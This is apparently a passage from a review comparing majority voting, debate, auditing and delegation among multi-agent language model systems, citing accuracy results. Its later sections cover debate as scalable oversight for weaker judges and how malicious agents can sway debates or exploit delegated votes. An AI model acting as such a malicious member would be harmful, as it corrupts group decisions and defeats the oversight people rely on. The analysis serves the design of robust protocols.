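Yang and colleagues applied AgentAuditor to the outputs of four multi-agent systems that used small models on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. It beat a majority vote over the same outputs by about 3.2 points on average. On outputs from a debate, it raised accuracy from 56.3% to 59.9%.

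The auditor can only help if at least one agent has reasoned correctly and the auditor identifies that reasoning as correct. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on AMC, a set of competition problems. A majority vote scores zero on these cases by definition. These two figures exclude any correct majorities that the auditor overturned, but the average gain of 3.2 points includes them.

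AgentAuditor used more compute than the majority vote it was compared with, because the auditor's calls came on top of the agents' work and the vote got no extra answers to make up for them. The researchers also trained the auditor on disagreements with known right answers, so that it would not simply side with the larger group. AgentAuditor is therefore a better way to use a fixed set of answers, but a larger vote might have closed some of the gap.

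### Diversity, confidence and delegation

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make debate perform better than the martingale theorem predicts. They report that their modified debate beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six reasoning tests.

The first change Zhu and colleagues make is to draw more answers than there are debaters and start the debate with the most varied selection. This makes it more likely that at least one debater starts with the right answer, but it discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of nine answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. A vote of all nine easily picks the right answer. The most varied selection of four contains one right answer and three wrong ones, so the debaters have to recognise the right one on its merits. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety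 helps assumes that more distinct starting answers never reduce the chance of success.

The second change is to train agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider the other agents' confidence. If confident agents are right more often, listening to them makes the group more accurate. But a vote can also use confidence, without any discussion. If two agents give the right answer with confidence 9 and three give a wrong one with confidence 4, a weighted vote picks the right answer by 18 to 12.

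The first change needs extra answers, but the majority vote, as Zhu and colleagues define it, counts only as many answers as there are debaters. The second change needs training. A fair test would take the majority vote over the whole pool of answers and use the same trained agents.

Ferreira and colleagues tested a simpler kind of weighting, based on each model's accuracy when working alone. For the teams of three different models, it widened the vote's lead over debate from 1.04 to 1.35 points. The formula for the weights matters, however. For a yes-or-no question, the standard weight for a member with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative if p is below one half. With m options, the correct weight is

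log(p(m − 1)/(1 − p))

A member that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions does much better than chance and should get a positive weight, but the yes-or-no formula gives it a negative one. Ferreira and colleagues tried both formulas. With the yes-or-no formula, the weighted vote did 1.7 points worse on average than a plain majority vote.

Delegation goes further than weighting, because a member gives its whole vote to another that it expects to do better. Whether this helps depends on the panel. If one member is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 74% of the time, so both weaker members should delegate to the strong one. If the strong member is instead joined by six independent members that are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 89% of the time, and delegating every vote to the strong member would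 lower that to 80%. Delegation is also risky when members may be malicious, because a Byzantine member that receives three other votes in a four-of-seven gate can approve anything by itself. None of the studies described here compared delegation with voting at equal compute.

### Debate to help a weaker judge

Debate can also help a judge who could not answer the question alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two strong models argue for different answers to questions about a story the judges had not read. With the debate, language model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without it, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

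*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate helped weaker judges more than hearing from a single model that argued for a randomly assigned answer. It also beat the judge's unaided answer when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Otherwise, the results were mixed.

Both papers tested whether debate helps the judge, not whether it beats a vote among the strong models. A vote might well be more accurate if those models are honest, but the judge would have to accept the result without checking it.

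The 2025 and 2026 comparisons of voting and debate described above gave the debaters no information that the judge lacked, so they neither confirm nor contradict these results. They do show that adding a judge does not always improve on a majority vote. Yang and colleagues had a model read the agents' full reasoning and choose the best answer. This model was 0.4 to 1.1 points less accurate than a majority vote in three of the four multi-agent systems and 0.1 points more accurate in the fourth. AgentAuditor did better in all four, perhaps because it compared only the steps where agents disagreed, or because of its training.

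### Malicious members

None of these studies compared voting with debate at equal compute when some members were malicious, so they do not show which protocol withstands such members better. The tests of Self-Anchored Consensus included adversaries but did not equalize compute.

The rates at which debate overturned wrong majorities also do not apply to groups with malicious members, because those reversals happened when honest agents changed their answers, which malicious agents will not do. If two of three debaters are malicious and the debate ends in a vote, the honest one is outvoted however well it argues.

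The statistical model of Choi and colleagues suggests how much one malicious debater could lower the accuracy of the others. Suppose that one of five agents always gives the same wrong answer, and that the four honest agents start out right 80% of the time, each with starting weights that add up to five. In the first round, an honest agent sees 3.2 right answers on average, instead of the four it would see if all five agents were honest. Its chance of being right falls to 72% after one round, 67% after two and 64% after three. With enough rounds, it would approach zero. In a sealed vote, the honest agents would stay at 80%. Real agents might hold out better, because they can examine the arguments, or worse, because a malicious agent can write convincing ones.
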